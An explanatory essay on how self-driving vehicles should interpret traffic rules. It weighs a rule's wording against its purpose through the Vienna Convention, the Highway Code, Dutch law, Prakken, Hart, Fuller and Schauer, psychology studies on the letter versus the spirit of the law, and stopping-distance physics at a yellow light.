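# Purpose and intent in traffic rules: how self-driving vehicles should interpret the law of the road

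## What traffic rules are for and how a self-driving vehicle meets them

Traffic law sets the rules for using public roads, such as which side to drive on, how fast to go, who goes first at a junction, and when to stop. Lawmakers wrote these rules for human drivers, mostly as short, general sentences, and drivers interpret them using background knowledge about what a red light or a painted line is for. A self-driving vehicle has to follow the same rules, but an automated driving system replaces the human driver. This system is the hardware and software that does all of the driving while no human watches the road.

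Most of the time, the rule is clear, the road is ordinary, and a self-driving vehicle only has to do what the rule requires. But some rules are vague or conflict with each other, and sometimes following a rule's wording would make the road less safe. Someone then has to decide whether the vehicle should follow the wording alone or also consider the harm the rule exists to prevent. The answer depends partly on how traffic codes work and partly on how the vehicles work.

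### The layers of a traffic code

Some rules in a traffic code take precedence over others. The United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), concluded in Vienna, is a treaty under which member countries keep their own rules of the road in line with a common text. Much of it consists of specific rules, such as those on overtaking or keeping near the edge of the road. Signs, traffic lights and road markings take precedence over these rules, and Article 5 requires road users to obey a sign even if it appears to contradict another traffic regulation. Under Article 6, instructions from an official directing traffic take precedence over both, so a driver whom a police officer waves through a red light is not breaking the law by going.

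Article 7, by contrast, is a general duty clause. It requires road users to avoid any behaviour likely to endanger or obstruct traffic, endanger people or damage property, without specifying a manoeuvre, speed or place. Such a clause applies to all driving, including situations the specific rules do not cover.

In Britain, *The Highway Code* sets out the rules for the public. Its chapter *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* includes rules from every layer. Rule 124 covers speed limits, rule 109 covers traffic lights and signs giving orders, rule 105 covers signals from police officers and traffic wardens, and rule 144 bans driving dangerously, without due care or without reasonable consideration for others.

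Only some lines of the Code are legally binding, though. The words MUST and MUST NOT mark a legal requirement, and anyone who disobeys it commits a criminal offence. Lines with "should" or "do not" are advice. Ignoring them does not in itself lead to prosecution, but a court may take the lapse into account when it decides who was liable for a crash. One rule can contain both kinds. Under rule H2, a driver MUST give way to a pedestrian who is on a zebra crossing, and should give way to one who is waiting at the kerb. The driver slows down and stops in both cases, and only the legal consequence of failing to do so differs. A developer who treated the whole Code as binding would get the law wrong, but a vehicle built without the "should" lines could meet every legal requirement and still drive in ways that count as evidence of liability after a crash.

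Prakken's *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* (2017) examines what a vehicle would need in order to obey the Dutch traffic rules. The Dutch code is unusually explicit about which rule takes priority. Temporary signs override permanent ones, the lowest of several conflicting speed limits applies, and an officer's instructions override both signs and rules, so a driver whom an officer stops in the middle of a junction does not violate the ban on blocking junctions. But the written priorities did not cover every conflict. The general rules on who gives way conflicted with a rule that drivers who are reversing, turning or changing lanes must give way to all other traffic. The legislation did not resolve this conflict, so even a program containing the whole code would have lacked an answer until 2002, when the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that the rule on these special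 manoeuvres takes priority.

The Dutch general duty clause, Article 5 of the Road Traffic Act, ranks above the detailed regulations. According to Prakken, it prohibits dangerous conduct that no specific rule forbids, and it can create an exception to a specific rule when obeying that rule would cause danger.

### Safe traffic and efficient traffic

Prakken finds two purposes in Dutch traffic law, safety and efficiency, and presumes that every other country's traffic law shares them. Article 5 forbids both causing danger on the road and impeding traffic. The Vienna treaty opens with the wish to make road traffic easier and safer. *The Highway Code* puts safety first and adds support for a "healthy, sustainable and efficient transport system".

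The two purposes are usually compatible, since crashes delay everyone. But they can conflict, as they did with an early Google car. Google had capped its cars at 25 mph for safety on roads with a 35 mph limit. Police in California stopped one that was doing 24 mph with a long queue behind it. The state forbids driving so slowly as to block the normal and reasonable movement of traffic, unless the low speed is necessary for safe operation or the law or a gradient requires it. In Prakken's view, the same driving would violate Article 5 in the Netherlands. Staying under the speed limit does not make such driving lawful, because the limit sets a maximum and does not permit every lower speed.

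Slowing down can itself break the law, which matters for engineers because it looks like the natural fallback for a machine in doubt. Whether the Google car was in the wrong depends on whether its low speed was necessary for safety, which can't be determined from the speed alone.

The same purposes are also a reason to follow rules to the letter. Road users can coordinate at speed with strangers only because each has a fair idea of what the others will do. Prakken, citing the legal philosopher Neil MacCormick, concludes that "reasoning from first principles" is undesirable in traffic. If every driver worked out at every junction what would be safest and quickest for all, junctions would become slower and less safe.

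### What an automated driving system does

A self-driving vehicle's cameras, radar and laser scanners feed software that works out where the vehicle is, what surrounds it and how everything is moving, usually with the help of a map. The software then predicts where other road users will be over the next few seconds and plans accordingly. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025), a survey of methods for building legal rules into self-driving systems, describes planning as often done in two stages. One program selects a manoeuvre, such as a change to the left lane, and another computes the exact path. The vehicle then steers, brakes or accelerates to follow the plan, and the cycle starts again.

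The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) defines a "tactical function", which includes perceiving the surroundings, deciding whether to overtake or change lanes, signalling, and choosing the proper speed. The "operational function" is the fine control of the vehicle's motion, through small corrections to hold the lane or the gap ahead and immediate reactions to avoid a crash. Most questions about how to read a traffic rule arise in the tactical function, because the system has normally decided which side of the line to be on before the vehicle makes small steering corrections.

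No self-driving system drives everywhere. Its developer specifies an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system may operate. Within that domain, the system must handle every reasonably foreseeable situation without a driver's help. This distinguishes it from driver assistance, which supports a driver but does not replace one, according to a regulation on EUR-Lex (the EU's legal database). *The Highway Code* mentions road type, time of day, weather, location and speed as possible limits on the domain. The EU's approval rules, in the version on EUR-Lex, cover vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a predefined route, and cars that park themselves in predefined facilities. The Commission caps the self-parking cars at 30 km/h.

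Some scenes inside the domain may still defeat the software. An operator can then offer remote assistance: a person in a control centre looks at what the cameras show and sends the system information or advice, for example that a road ahead is closed, while the system goes on doing the driving. (If the distant person steers and brakes, that is remote driving, a separate arrangement.)

When the trip cannot continue, the system brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. *Minimal risk condition* (2020), from the British standards body BSI, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The reasons it lists for entering this condition include mechanical breakdown, failure of the driving system and departure from the operational design domain. The definition requires less than the name suggests. BSI's first version, published five months earlier, described a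 state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised", but the current one requires only a reduction. A proposal for UN guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, uses "mitigation" instead of "minimal", which seems more accurate. Its examples of where a vehicle might stop include the shoulder, the nearest parking spot and the lane in which it was already driving. A vehicle that stops in its lane may be stable, but it is also an obstruction, so the general duty clause is relevant.

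### Applying a rule from inside the vehicle

Applying a traffic rule means classifying the scene, finding out what the law requires in that kind of scene, and choosing an action that complies.

Traffic rules use categories that can be hard for software to recognise. Dutch road users may not cut across a military column or a motorised funeral procession, and drivers have to give way to people who move with difficulty. A human easily recognises a hearse or a limp, but software has to identify them from sensor data. Prakken also cites a 2014 press account in which Google's car registered pedestrians only as moving, column-shaped blurs of pixels, so it could not have recognised a police officer waving at traffic to stop. That account is not evidence about present vehicles, but they still have to obey the officer as well as avoid hitting her. Other terms require judgement even when the sensors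 work perfectly, because they have open texture, meaning that they are clear in standard cases and undecided at the margins. For example, a Dutch driver must stop at a yellow light unless the light is so close that stopping is "not reasonably possible".

A sign or an officer may have displaced a traffic rule, so looking up one rule is not enough to find what the law requires. Manas and colleagues describe a planner that retrieves the traffic rules relevant to the scene and then removes every unlawful manoeuvre from its options. When the vehicle enters a no-passing zone, for instance, the planner disables lane changes for overtaking. Choosing among the rest is then an ordinary planning problem. This simple design works as long as at least one acceptable manoeuvre remains.

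The law also affects how a self-driving vehicle should predict what other road users will do. Dutch law makes the owner of a motor vehicle liable for a collision with a cyclist or pedestrian unless the owner can prove force majeure, and courts hardly ever accept that plea. They hold that a motorist should have anticipated a cyclist without lights or a person who suddenly crosses the road. One court remarked that unlit cyclists are not unusual in a large city like Amsterdam. Prakken suggests something close to a general expectation that others keep the rules, but a system that counted on this would fall short of what these courts expect, even if it kept every rule itself.

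An automated driving system that applies traffic rules does, in some respects, the same work as a judge. Both have to match norms to facts and deal with vague terms, conflicting rules and unforeseen exceptions. Prakken's comparison of the two is useful mainly for the differences. A judge classifies what somebody else did, well after the event, when opposing parties have presented their evidence and arguments, and then has to justify the result. An automated driving system has to classify its own next action in the time that traffic allows, with no opponent to point out a better reading and, in many cases, no human who could check or override the decision. It also mostly meets mundane situations in which the legal answer is plain, whereas courts see the disputes.

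Prakken adds, correctly, that the system has no evidential problems "in the legal sense", but it must still deal with uncertainty about the facts, and he himself reports the view that making sense of sensor data is probably the hardest part of the design. He also thinks that the system has less need than a judge to explain its decisions, and that a log of its internal actions may be enough for the court if something goes wrong. Manas and colleagues go further and argue that the software must provide legally defensible explanations of its actions, particularly after accidents. The draft UN regulation on automated driving systems requires at least the log. According to UN News (2026), vehicles will have to carry a data storage system that records safety-relevant data and keeps it available for oversight. Countries can object to the draft until late January 2027 (United Nations, 2026). A record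 of what the software computed does not by itself give a reason for what the vehicle did, and the lack of a reason will matter most when the vehicle departed from a rule on purpose.

Prakken's best-known distinction concerns whether a self-driving vehicle should ever break a traffic rule. Behaviour is *rule-governed* if the legal rules determine what the system does, and *rule-guided* if the system weighs them alongside social conventions, people's goals and common sense, which sometimes override them. He holds that self-driving vehicles should be rule-guided, because their job is to get from one place to another and some illegal driving is socially acceptable. His examples are slightly speeding in a queue of cars that are all a few miles per hour over the limit, and passing a stationary vehicle where changing lanes is forbidden but nothing is approaching.

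Prakken offers no evidence that people accept these things, least of all from a machine. His example of passing a stationary vehicle is stronger than his speeding example, because passing gets a blocked road moving again, which is one of the purposes of traffic law, while speeding gains little except the good will of the drivers behind. He also adds a condition: even a rule-guided system needs an exact account of what the law requires, since otherwise it cannot detect that it is departing from a rule or weigh the drawbacks of doing so.

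### A broken-down van

In his second example, a self-driving car is travelling along a road with one lane in each direction. A broken-down van fills the lane ahead. The centre line is solid, so drivers may not cross it, and there is no room to pass on the near side. The car stops behind the van. There is no police officer or temporary sign to direct traffic. The van will not move until a recovery truck comes, and a queue is forming.

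If the car stays where it is, it follows the wording of the rule about the line but adds to the obstruction. Crossing the line breaks that wording and puts the car on the side meant for oncoming traffic for a few seconds. The system could request remote assistance, but the person who answers would still have to decide whether to cross the line to pass the van. A minimal risk condition would not help either, because the car is already stopped.

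The puzzle hardly arises in Britain, because Rule 129, in *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, expressly lets a driver cross a solid white line if necessary to pass a stationary vehicle, provided the road is clear. Prakken classes the same manoeuvre as illegal where changing lanes is forbidden. Suppose, then, that the road is in a country whose code has the solid line but no such exception, and that the oncoming lane is empty as far as the car's sensors reach.

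## The wording of a rule, its purpose and the lawmaker's intent

People who disagree about whether the car may pass the van are often talking about different things. Some are thinking about the wording of the solid-line rule, some about the harm the line prevents, and others about what the lawmakers were trying to do or whether the police would care.

### Wording, purpose, intent and enforcement

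The wording of a rule is its text, read in the ordinary meaning of the words. Here, the text forbids drivers to cross a solid centre line. Ordinary meaning includes some context. For example, Dutch drivers have to keep right "as much as possible". Prakken takes this to mean as far right as is reasonable in the traffic at the time, not as far as is physically possible, which would mean driving along the kerb.

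A rule's purpose is the good it serves or the harm it prevents. Greenawalt (1997), in *The Nature of Rules and the Meaning of Meaning*, illustrates the difference between wording and purpose with a parent who tells a teenager not to go out at night. The words require the teenager to stay home from early evening until shortly before sunrise, but the parent's aim is to keep the teenager away from drugs. A midnight walk with a grandparent would break the instruction without defeating its purpose.

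The purpose of a rule can differ from the intent of its lawmakers. Intent is what the lawmakers who wrote the rule meant to achieve, which is a historical fact about particular people. In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, the legal philosopher Schauer (2008) distinguishes it from the purpose that a reasonable person would see a reasonable law as serving. The drafters may never have thought of the case at hand, or may have wanted the same rule for different reasons. In either case, their intent gives no answer, even if everyone can see what the rule is good for.

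Courts can also follow a law's wording even when the lawmaker obviously intended something else. One US statute required filings "before December 31", although Congress had evidently meant to include the 31st. In *United States v. Locke* (1985), the Supreme Court applied the deadline as written and ruled against people who had filed on that day.

Enforcement, meaning what police, prosecutors and courts do about a breach, is easy to confuse with a rule's purpose. In Philosophy Talk's *Are Rules Meant to Be Broken?*, a radio conversation between two philosophers, Ray Briggs claims that everyone knows a 65 mph limit "really means 70". Briggs argues that the spirit of the law is to keep people safe, and that it can be unsafe to drive more slowly than everyone else. Josh Landy answers that a driver doing 70 is still breaking the law and that the police can stop him. Briggs conflates what police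 tolerate with what is safe. Even where police tolerate 70 mph, their tolerance does not settle whether that speed is safe on a given road on a given night. A developer who copied the tolerance would be predicting fines rather than interpreting the rule.

### Vehicles in the park

Since 1958, legal philosophers have debated how much a rule's wording can settle by itself, mostly using the example of a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a park. The example comes from *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958). The rule plainly excludes an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a penumbra of debatable cases. He thought there had to be a core because otherwise nobody could use general words to communicate a rule. An official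 just applies the law to cases in the core, but has to decide cases in the penumbra partly on the basis of what the law ought to be, because the wording does not settle them.

Hart was arguing against the legal realists, who held that rules leave the outcome of most disputes open. He thought they had generalised from the hard cases that reach appeal courts and forgotten the easy ones that never go to court.

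Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, disputed the idea that a rule's words have a core of settled meaning. In his example, local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Other citizens think it an eyesore and invoke the rule against vehicles in the park. A truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but this one makes no noise and will not run anyone over. Fuller argued that easy cases are easy because every likely purpose of the rule gives the same result. A noisy car must be excluded whether the rule protects quiet or people out for a stroll, so readers reach that conclusion without noticing that they have considered the rule's purpose.

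In Fuller's second example, a statute makes sleeping in a railway station an offence with a five-dollar fine. The police bring two men before a judge. One is a passenger who was waiting at 3 a.m. for a delayed train and dozed off sitting upright. The other had brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but an officer arrested him before he fell asleep. Fuller asks whether a judge who fined the man with the blanket and released the passenger would be unfaithful to the law, and he clearly expects the answer no.

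Schauer thinks the station is the better example, because a truck on a pedestal might no longer be a vehicle, whereas the passenger was asleep by any definition. He also uses the truck to argue against Fuller. If the patriots had wanted a bed of poppies as their memorial, nobody could have invoked the rule. The truck is a puzzle only because the word "vehicle" covers it before anyone asks what the rule is for. So words carry meaning independently of a rule's purpose, and Fuller was wrong to deny it. But the problem he raised remains, because applying the clear meaning sometimes gives a bad result.

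Hart later conceded, in a 1983 preface, that a legal system could define the core of a rule by its purpose or its makers' intent instead of its wording. The remaining disagreement between his view and Fuller's was over whether law has to work this way, as Fuller believed, or merely may.

The broken-down van is much more like the truck and the sleeping passenger than like Hart's roller skates. Everyone knows what a solid line is and what it means to cross one, so a sharper definition would not help. The developer has to decide whether the clear words should prevail. The Dutch rule on yellow lights is different because its words are unclear in borderline cases, and specifying a braking distance could help.

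Most cases are like neither of these. Schauer ends with a driver who arrives at the park in a pickup truck with family and a picnic, reads the sign at the gate and turns round.

### Rules as generalisations

*Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991), which summarises the theory from Schauer's book *Playing by the Rules*, explains why a clearly worded rule can give bad results. A rule attaches a consequence to a class of cases. The feature that defines the class is usually easy to recognise and usually accompanies the harm the lawmaker wants to prevent, but the match is rarely perfect.

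His traffic example is a minimum driving age of sixteen. The aim is to let only responsible people drive, and age stands in for responsibility. The rule is over-inclusive because it bars fifteen-year-olds who would drive well, and under-inclusive because it does nothing about adults who drive badly. Speed limits have both faults too. DeCew, in a review of the book, cites the claim that driving over 55 mph is hazardous as an over-inclusive generalisation. On a straight, dry, empty road, driving at 60 mph could harm nobody. The same limit is under-inclusive in thick fog, where a driver doing 50 mph complies with it and may still kill someone. A general duty clause covers the driver in the fog, but it does not obviously help the one on the empty road.

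Lawmakers often have good reasons to accept a rule whose wording doesn't fit its purpose exactly. Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014), in *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, give the example of parking spaces for disabled people. An officer can check a permit on a windscreen much more easily than a driver's health, so the rule depends on the permit, and some people exploit this. They also discuss a university car park where no car may stand "upon or across the line". The rule is meant to stop cars from taking up two spaces, but it also covers a car whose wheels cross the line next to a blank wall. A ban on parking partly in two spaces would spare that driver, but it would miss a car that sticks out from the end of a row into a bend where other cars have to turn. Both versions give the wrong result in some cases, and a version that was right in every case would be too long for anyone to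 read.

Correcting a rule's over-inclusion raises different problems from correcting its under-inclusion. Schauer uses the example of a restaurant with a "no dogs" rule. A manager who admits a well-behaved guide dog narrows the rule, while one who turns away a bear or a pig extends it. Schauer suggests that an official asserts less authority in narrowing a rule than in extending it, although he warns that this depends on which kind of official mistake one fears more. For a driver, who applies the rule to her own conduct, extending the rule is less of a problem than narrowing it. She can correct the under-inclusion of a 55 mph limit by driving at 30 mph in fog, which breaks no rule, but to correct the over-inclusion of the solid line she has to do what the rule's words forbid. A self-driving vehicle is in the driver's position, so it can often follow a rule's purpose by driving more carefully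 than the wording requires without legal difficulty, as long as it does not obstruct traffic.

Over- and under-inclusion do not by themselves show that anyone should depart from the words. Schauer's central claim is that something counts as a rule only if its wording keeps some force in the cases where it misses its purpose. He calls such a generalisation "entrenched", and he contrasts several ways of making a decision, which are really points on a scale:

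- Someone who treats the solid line as a rule of thumb crosses as soon as crossing looks better on the whole.
- Someone who practises what Schauer calls rule-sensitive particularism does the same, but first counts the value of having a rule about solid lines as one of the reasons for waiting.
- Someone who treats the rule as conclusive waits for the recovery truck.
- Someone who treats the rule as a presumption waits unless there is a reason "of great strength" to go.

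Schauer thinks American law is best described as treating rules as presumptions. Judges sometimes set a rule aside when its result is outrageous, as a New York court did in 1889 when it refused to let a murderer inherit from the grandfather he had killed. But they also apply many rules whose results they openly dislike, which they would be unlikely to do if they treated rules only as rules of thumb.

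A presumption is attractive for the road because drivers would not have to reconsider every rule at every junction. But a driver cannot know that there is no strong reason to break a rule without looking for one, and a full search would amount to deciding the case from scratch. Schauer tentatively suggests that the decision-maker take only a quick look and follow the rule unless there is an obvious reason not to. Human drivers do this without effort, but for a machine, someone has to specify what counts as obvious. Schauer also leaves the strength of the presumption open, so his theory does not settle whether a two-hour wait for a recovery truck is reason enough to cross the line.

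Greenawalt accepts much of this account but rejects the strong literalism about meaning that Schauer attaches to it. He argues that the theory of rules is compatible with several views of what words mean. This seems right, so a developer can use the distinction between entrenched rules and rules of thumb without first choosing among those views.

### What the solid line is for

Interpreting a rule by its purpose requires stating that purpose, and the same rule can be given several. Each of the following could plausibly explain the solid line on the road with the van.

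| Purpose of the line | What the car has to find out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No overtaking here | Whether passing a stationary van counts as overtaking | If it does, wait, however empty the road is |
| No head-on collisions | Whether the oncoming lane will stay clear until the car is back on its own side | If it will, the line gives no reason to wait |
| Safe traffic | Whether crossing is safer than waiting, counting every kind of danger | Wait, unless the stationary queue is itself the greater danger |
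| Safe and efficient traffic | Whether the time saved is worth the added risk | Probably go, at a rate of exchange between minutes and risk that someone has to set |

The difference between the second and third rows is easy to miss. An empty oncoming lane removes the danger of a head-on collision, but the driver might still step out from behind the van, or a following car might copy the manoeuvre with a worse view. If the queue is in no danger, safety alone favours waiting, and the reason to pass the van is efficiency.

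Schauer points out that a rule serves a purpose, which in turn serves a deeper purpose, and so on. If a reader may set aside the words for the sake of the purpose, it is unclear why she may not set aside that purpose for the sake of the deeper one. If she keeps going, she ends up asking what would be best, all things considered, and the rule no longer plays any part in her decision. But she can stop after one step by treating the immediate purpose as fixed. Schauer doubts that Hart, even after his concession, would have let a judge go beyond the purpose of the particular rule, whereas Fuller thought that law as a whole had a purpose which judges should not frustrate.

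One way to decide how broadly to state the purpose is to ask which purpose explains why the line is solid here and broken half a mile further on. "No overtaking here" merely repeats the rule, and "safe traffic" would explain any rule in the code. "No head-on collisions" explains the difference if the solid stretch is where drivers cannot see far enough ahead. This test is consistent with Schauer's point about rules themselves, that they could hardly constrain anyone unless the narrower rule usually took priority over the broader one.

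The test doesn't always work, because highway engineers may have painted this line on account of a hidden driveway or a record of crashes, and a car cannot work that out from the paint. Even when the line's purpose is narrow enough that it gives no reason to wait, the reason to go has to come from somewhere else, such as the duty not to obstruct traffic.

### The argument for reading by purpose, and its critics

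The argument for letting purpose prevail over wording has four premises:

1. A traffic rule has a purpose, and a competent reader can tell what it is.
2. The wording is a generalisation, so in some cases following it does nothing for the purpose or works against it.
3. In those cases, the wording provides no reason to act as it says.
4. Whoever applies the rule can recognise those cases and has the authority to act on them.

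If all four are true, a driver should follow the purpose wherever the two diverge.

Critics of the claim that a competent reader can tell a rule's purpose say that judges and engineers will find the purpose they prefer. The table above shows how much choice they have. A company that sells rides gains from every minute saved, so its engineers have a motive to settle on "safe and efficient traffic" and then give saved time generous weight against safety. Garcia and colleagues worry that police may also be selective, holding people who look foreign to the letter of the law and judging everyone else by its spirit, and that an officer who does this can always cite the letter as justification.

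Purpose limits discretion to some extent. Schauer notes that a judge who must serve a rule's purpose is in theory less free than one who may legislate as she thinks best, which Hart allowed judges to do in the penumbra. An engineer can also write down the purpose assumed for each rule in the software, and a regulator can then dispute it. This reply works well for the solid line, where one purpose fits much better than the rest, but less well for a speed limit, which might serve quiet or fuel economy as well as safety.

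Nearly everyone accepts that a rule's wording sometimes misfires, but an apparent misfire may be deliberate. Under the legal maxim *expressio unius*, mentioning some things implies excluding others. If lawmakers listed some exceptions to the solid-line rule and left out Britain's exception for stationary vehicles, they may not have wanted it. Schauer treats the strength of such inferences as an open question, and they are often weak because nobody can foresee everything. The inference has some force in the case of the van, because vehicles break down every day and it is hard to believe that nobody thought of that.

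The premise that a rule's wording provides no reason of its own is the hardest one to defend for traffic rules. MacCormick's objection to reasoning from first principles applies directly to it. If each driver crossed solid lines according to her own view of the danger, oncoming drivers could infer very little from a line. The wording therefore provides a reason to comply even where the purpose gives none, because other people have planned around it.

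Defenders of purpose can answer that people plan around what others do, which may differ from the text. Schauer mentions that umpires in baseball's two major leagues used to call different strike zones from the same rule book, and an umpire was not free to use the other league's zone. If drivers in some region routinely cross a solid line to pass broken-down vehicles, a car that refuses will surprise them. Schauer himself, who defends rules, calls the virtues of predictability and certainty "often overstated". However, a car that crosses the line into a lane that looks empty can still surprise someone, because the driver who relies most on the line is the one still hidden round the bend.

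A separate objection to the same premise is that people should have fair notice of what the law requires, and they can read words more easily than purposes. The man with the blanket could have complained that he had not slept. For a time, Montana required only that drivers go at a "reasonable and prudent" speed. Schauer gives this as an example of language so vague that it has no clear cases on its own. The state's Supreme Court invalidated the rule in 1998.

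The need for fair notice is a reason not to use a rule's purpose to punish conduct that its words allow. It is a much weaker reason not to use purpose to excuse conduct that the words forbid, since a driver who expected a fine is not wronged by escaping it. But a driver who wants to rely on such an excuse has to act before any court has said whether it shares her reading of the purpose, and so does a company that programs a car to cross the line.

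The remaining premise concerns the competence and authority of whoever applies the rule. Schauer accepts that faithful rule-following produces some results that are unjust or "downright silly". His point is that people who are free to depart from rules also produce silly results, because they misjudge when a departure is justified. The comparison is between two expected costs, each of them a frequency multiplied by a harm. Following the words is the better policy when

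*(how often the words give a wrong result) × (harm when they do) < (how often people depart wrongly) × (harm when they do).*

Obeying a solid line mostly causes common but small harms, such as queues behind vans, while letting cars decide when to cross it mostly causes rare but terrible ones. Two people can therefore agree that a particular car should cross a particular line and still disagree about whether cars should have a general permission to do so. Schauer says that whether following a rule's words does less harm depends on the decision-makers and the setting, so the comparison has to be made for each kind of rule and each kind of driver.

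Someone can judge correctly that departing from a rule would serve its purpose and still lack the authority to do so. The US Constitution sets a minimum age of thirty for senators. Congress might correctly judge that thirty-five would better ensure maturity, but it has no authority to make that change. Schauer is similarly reluctant to let a police officer carry out electronic surveillance without a court order, even if the officer has judged the case correctly. Using an exception already on the list is part of applying the rule, but adding one revises the rule, which requires the authority to do so. On this view, a British driver who passes the van applies the law, while a driver who does the same under a code without the exception rewrites it.

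The best reply is that lawmakers can share that power and often do. They can write an exception into the code, as Britain has, or rank a general duty clause above the specific rules, as the Netherlands has. Courts may also excuse a breach afterwards, and Schauer accepts that letting judges revise rules may help a society avoid results it could not tolerate. Where lawmakers have not shared their power in any of these ways, the argument for crossing the line is weakest, even if the road is empty.

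### How people judge the letter and the spirit

Several of these replies depend on what ordinary people expect of each other, which psychologists can test. Garcia and colleagues ran five online studies with adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They defined the spirit of a law as its "perceived intention", meaning what an ordinary person takes the law to be for. This is closer to the law's purpose than to what lawmakers originally intended.

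In three of the studies, each participant imagined being the driver in one of two versions of a case and answered three yes-or-no questions. The table gives the percentage who said that the act was illegal, that it violated the law's intention, and that they should get a ticket.

| Case | Illegal | Violated the intention | Ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 mph in a 55 mph zone | 75.0 | 40.0 | 0.0 |
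| 87 mph in a 55 mph zone | 90.2 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Parked across the line, next to a wall | 87.1 | 51.6 | 51.6 |
| Parked across the line, into another space | 93.1 | 96.6 | 96.6 |
| Disabled driver in a disabled space, no permit plate | 83.3 | 36.7 | 56.7 |
| Non-disabled driver in a disabled space, with permit plate | 23.3 | 80.0 | 33.3 |

In the speeding study of 81 participants, nobody wanted a ticket for 57 mph, although three-quarters recognised that it was illegal. This is consistent with people judging by the spirit of the law, but they may simply forgive small breaches, because 87 mph also breaks the letter of the law by far more than 57 mph does.

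The parking study, with 61 participants, dealt with that problem. Participants saw photographs of the same car over a line, either towards a wall or into a neighbouring space, and were told that the rule existed to prevent obstruction and double-parking. Almost everyone thought they deserved a ticket when the car was in the neighbouring space, but only about half did when it was beside the wall, so purpose evidently mattered. Yet about half still accepted a ticket for a breach that obstructed nobody, which we would expect if Schauer is right that a rule's wording has some force of its own.

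Another study asked 122 people to rate three breaches, committed either by themselves or by somebody else. One was driving at 80 mph in a 65 mph zone to get home before dark, when the driver's vision becomes impaired. The others were failing to declare a $500 fee and catching eight trout where the limit was six. The more strongly people felt that an act violated the law's intention, the more they favoured a penalty, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.67. A study of a real shooting under a "stand-your-ground" self-defence law found a correlation of 0.60 among 40 people. These correlations don't show which judgment influences the other. Someone who already blames the driver may conclude for that reason that he must have violated the spirit of the law.

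The study of disabled parking, with 60 participants, is the most relevant to the van because it set a rule's wording against its purpose. In the first situation, a disabled driver had borrowed a friend's car without the permit plate. In the second, a driver who was not disabled had a car with one. Garcia and colleagues emphasise that a third of the people in the second situation thought they deserved a ticket, even though they had complied with the wording. But more people, 56.7 per cent, accepted a ticket in the first situation, where the driver had broken the wording but was the sort of person the space was for. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06), so it is suggestive at best. The researchers had also told every participant what the parking rule was for, so participants did not have to choose between possible purposes, such as "no head-on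 collisions" and "safe and efficient traffic".

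## Why ordinary driving needs judgement

A self-driving car has to decide, many times on every trip, how much risk to accept for how much progress. These decisions come up far more often than broken-down vans, which are rare enough that a developer might leave them to remote assistance. Traffic codes leave many of these decisions open, partly because some of their terms are vague and partly because quite different ways of driving can all be lawful.

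Much of the public debate about the ethics of self-driving cars has been about trolley cases, imagined emergencies in which a car has to hit one person or another. Himmelreich, a philosopher then at Stanford, calls extreme situations "a distraction" and thinks that crosswalks and the design of the traffic system raise harder questions. Because these questions affect everyone in a city, he argues that the city has to agree on answers that balance competing interests.

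It takes judgement to decide how much to slow down for someone who is standing near a crosswalk and might step out. A human driver who slows down too little endangers people along her own route. The developer of a self-driving car makes this decision for every car in the fleet, so it works like a public policy, although the public had no say in it.

### Vague terms in the Dutch rules

Dutch traffic law contains several open-textured terms. According to Prakken, drivers may use the horn or flash their lights only to avert a threat of danger, may use a motorway shoulder only in an emergency, and may not make "unnecessary" noise. A flashing yellow light requires them to be careful. Each of these rules has clear cases. A driver may sound the horn to warn a child running into the road, but not to greet a friend. But if the car alongside is drifting slowly towards the lane marking, someone has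 to decide how likely a collision must be before it counts as a threat.

The duty to keep right "as much as possible" applies almost all the time, because a moving car always has some position in its lane. Suppose the lane is 3.2 metres wide and the car is 2 metres wide with its mirrors, leaving 1.2 metres to divide between the two sides. If cars are parked on the right, passing 20 centimetres from them follows the wording most closely, but an opening door would hit the car. Leaving a metre for the doors puts the car only 20 centimetres from the centre line and oncoming traffic. Every position in between shifts some risk from one group of people to another.

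Knowing the purpose of the keep-right rule helps only a little. The rule separates traffic going in opposite directions, which explains why the car should not straddle the centre line, but a developer can't work out from that how many centimetres to leave for the doors.

Liability law adds further duties of this kind. Dutch courts expect motorists to take more care than usual near bus stops, pedestrian crossings, bicycle paths and obstacles, but do not specify a speed. When two motor vehicles collide, only a driver who drove perfectly can fully escape liability. A company that considered only these rules would make its cars very cautious, and the cars might then violate the ban on impeding traffic.

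### A yellow light at 50 km/h

Some simple physics shows how much the Dutch exception for yellow lights, where stopping is "not reasonably possible", leaves open.

A car that travels at speed *v*, reacts after *t* seconds and then brakes at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of

*d = vt + v²/2a*

to stop. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, a car with a one-second reaction travels about 14 metres before it begins to brake. Gentle braking, at 3 m/s², takes another 32 metres, so the car needs about 46 metres in all. Hard braking, at 6 m/s², reduces the total to about 30 metres.

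Beyond 46 metres, the car can stop gently, which is clearly reasonable. Within 30 metres, it cannot stop before the line unless it brakes even harder. Between these distances, stopping is physically possible, but whether it is reasonably possible depends largely on what could happen behind the car.

Suppose another driver is following at the same speed. She takes 1.5 seconds to react to the brake lights and can then brake at up to 6 m/s². The table shows the gap she needs to avoid a collision.

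| Braking by the self-driving car | Distance it needs to stop | Gap the driver behind needs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 46 m | 7 m |
| 4 m/s² | 38 m | 13 m |
| 6 m/s² | 30 m | 21 m |

If she follows one second behind, her gap is about 14 metres. She stops easily when the car ahead brakes gently. When it brakes at 4 m/s², she stops with about a metre to spare, but if she takes two seconds to react, she hits it. When it brakes at 6 m/s², she hits it at more than 30 km/h, even if she reacts in a second and a half.

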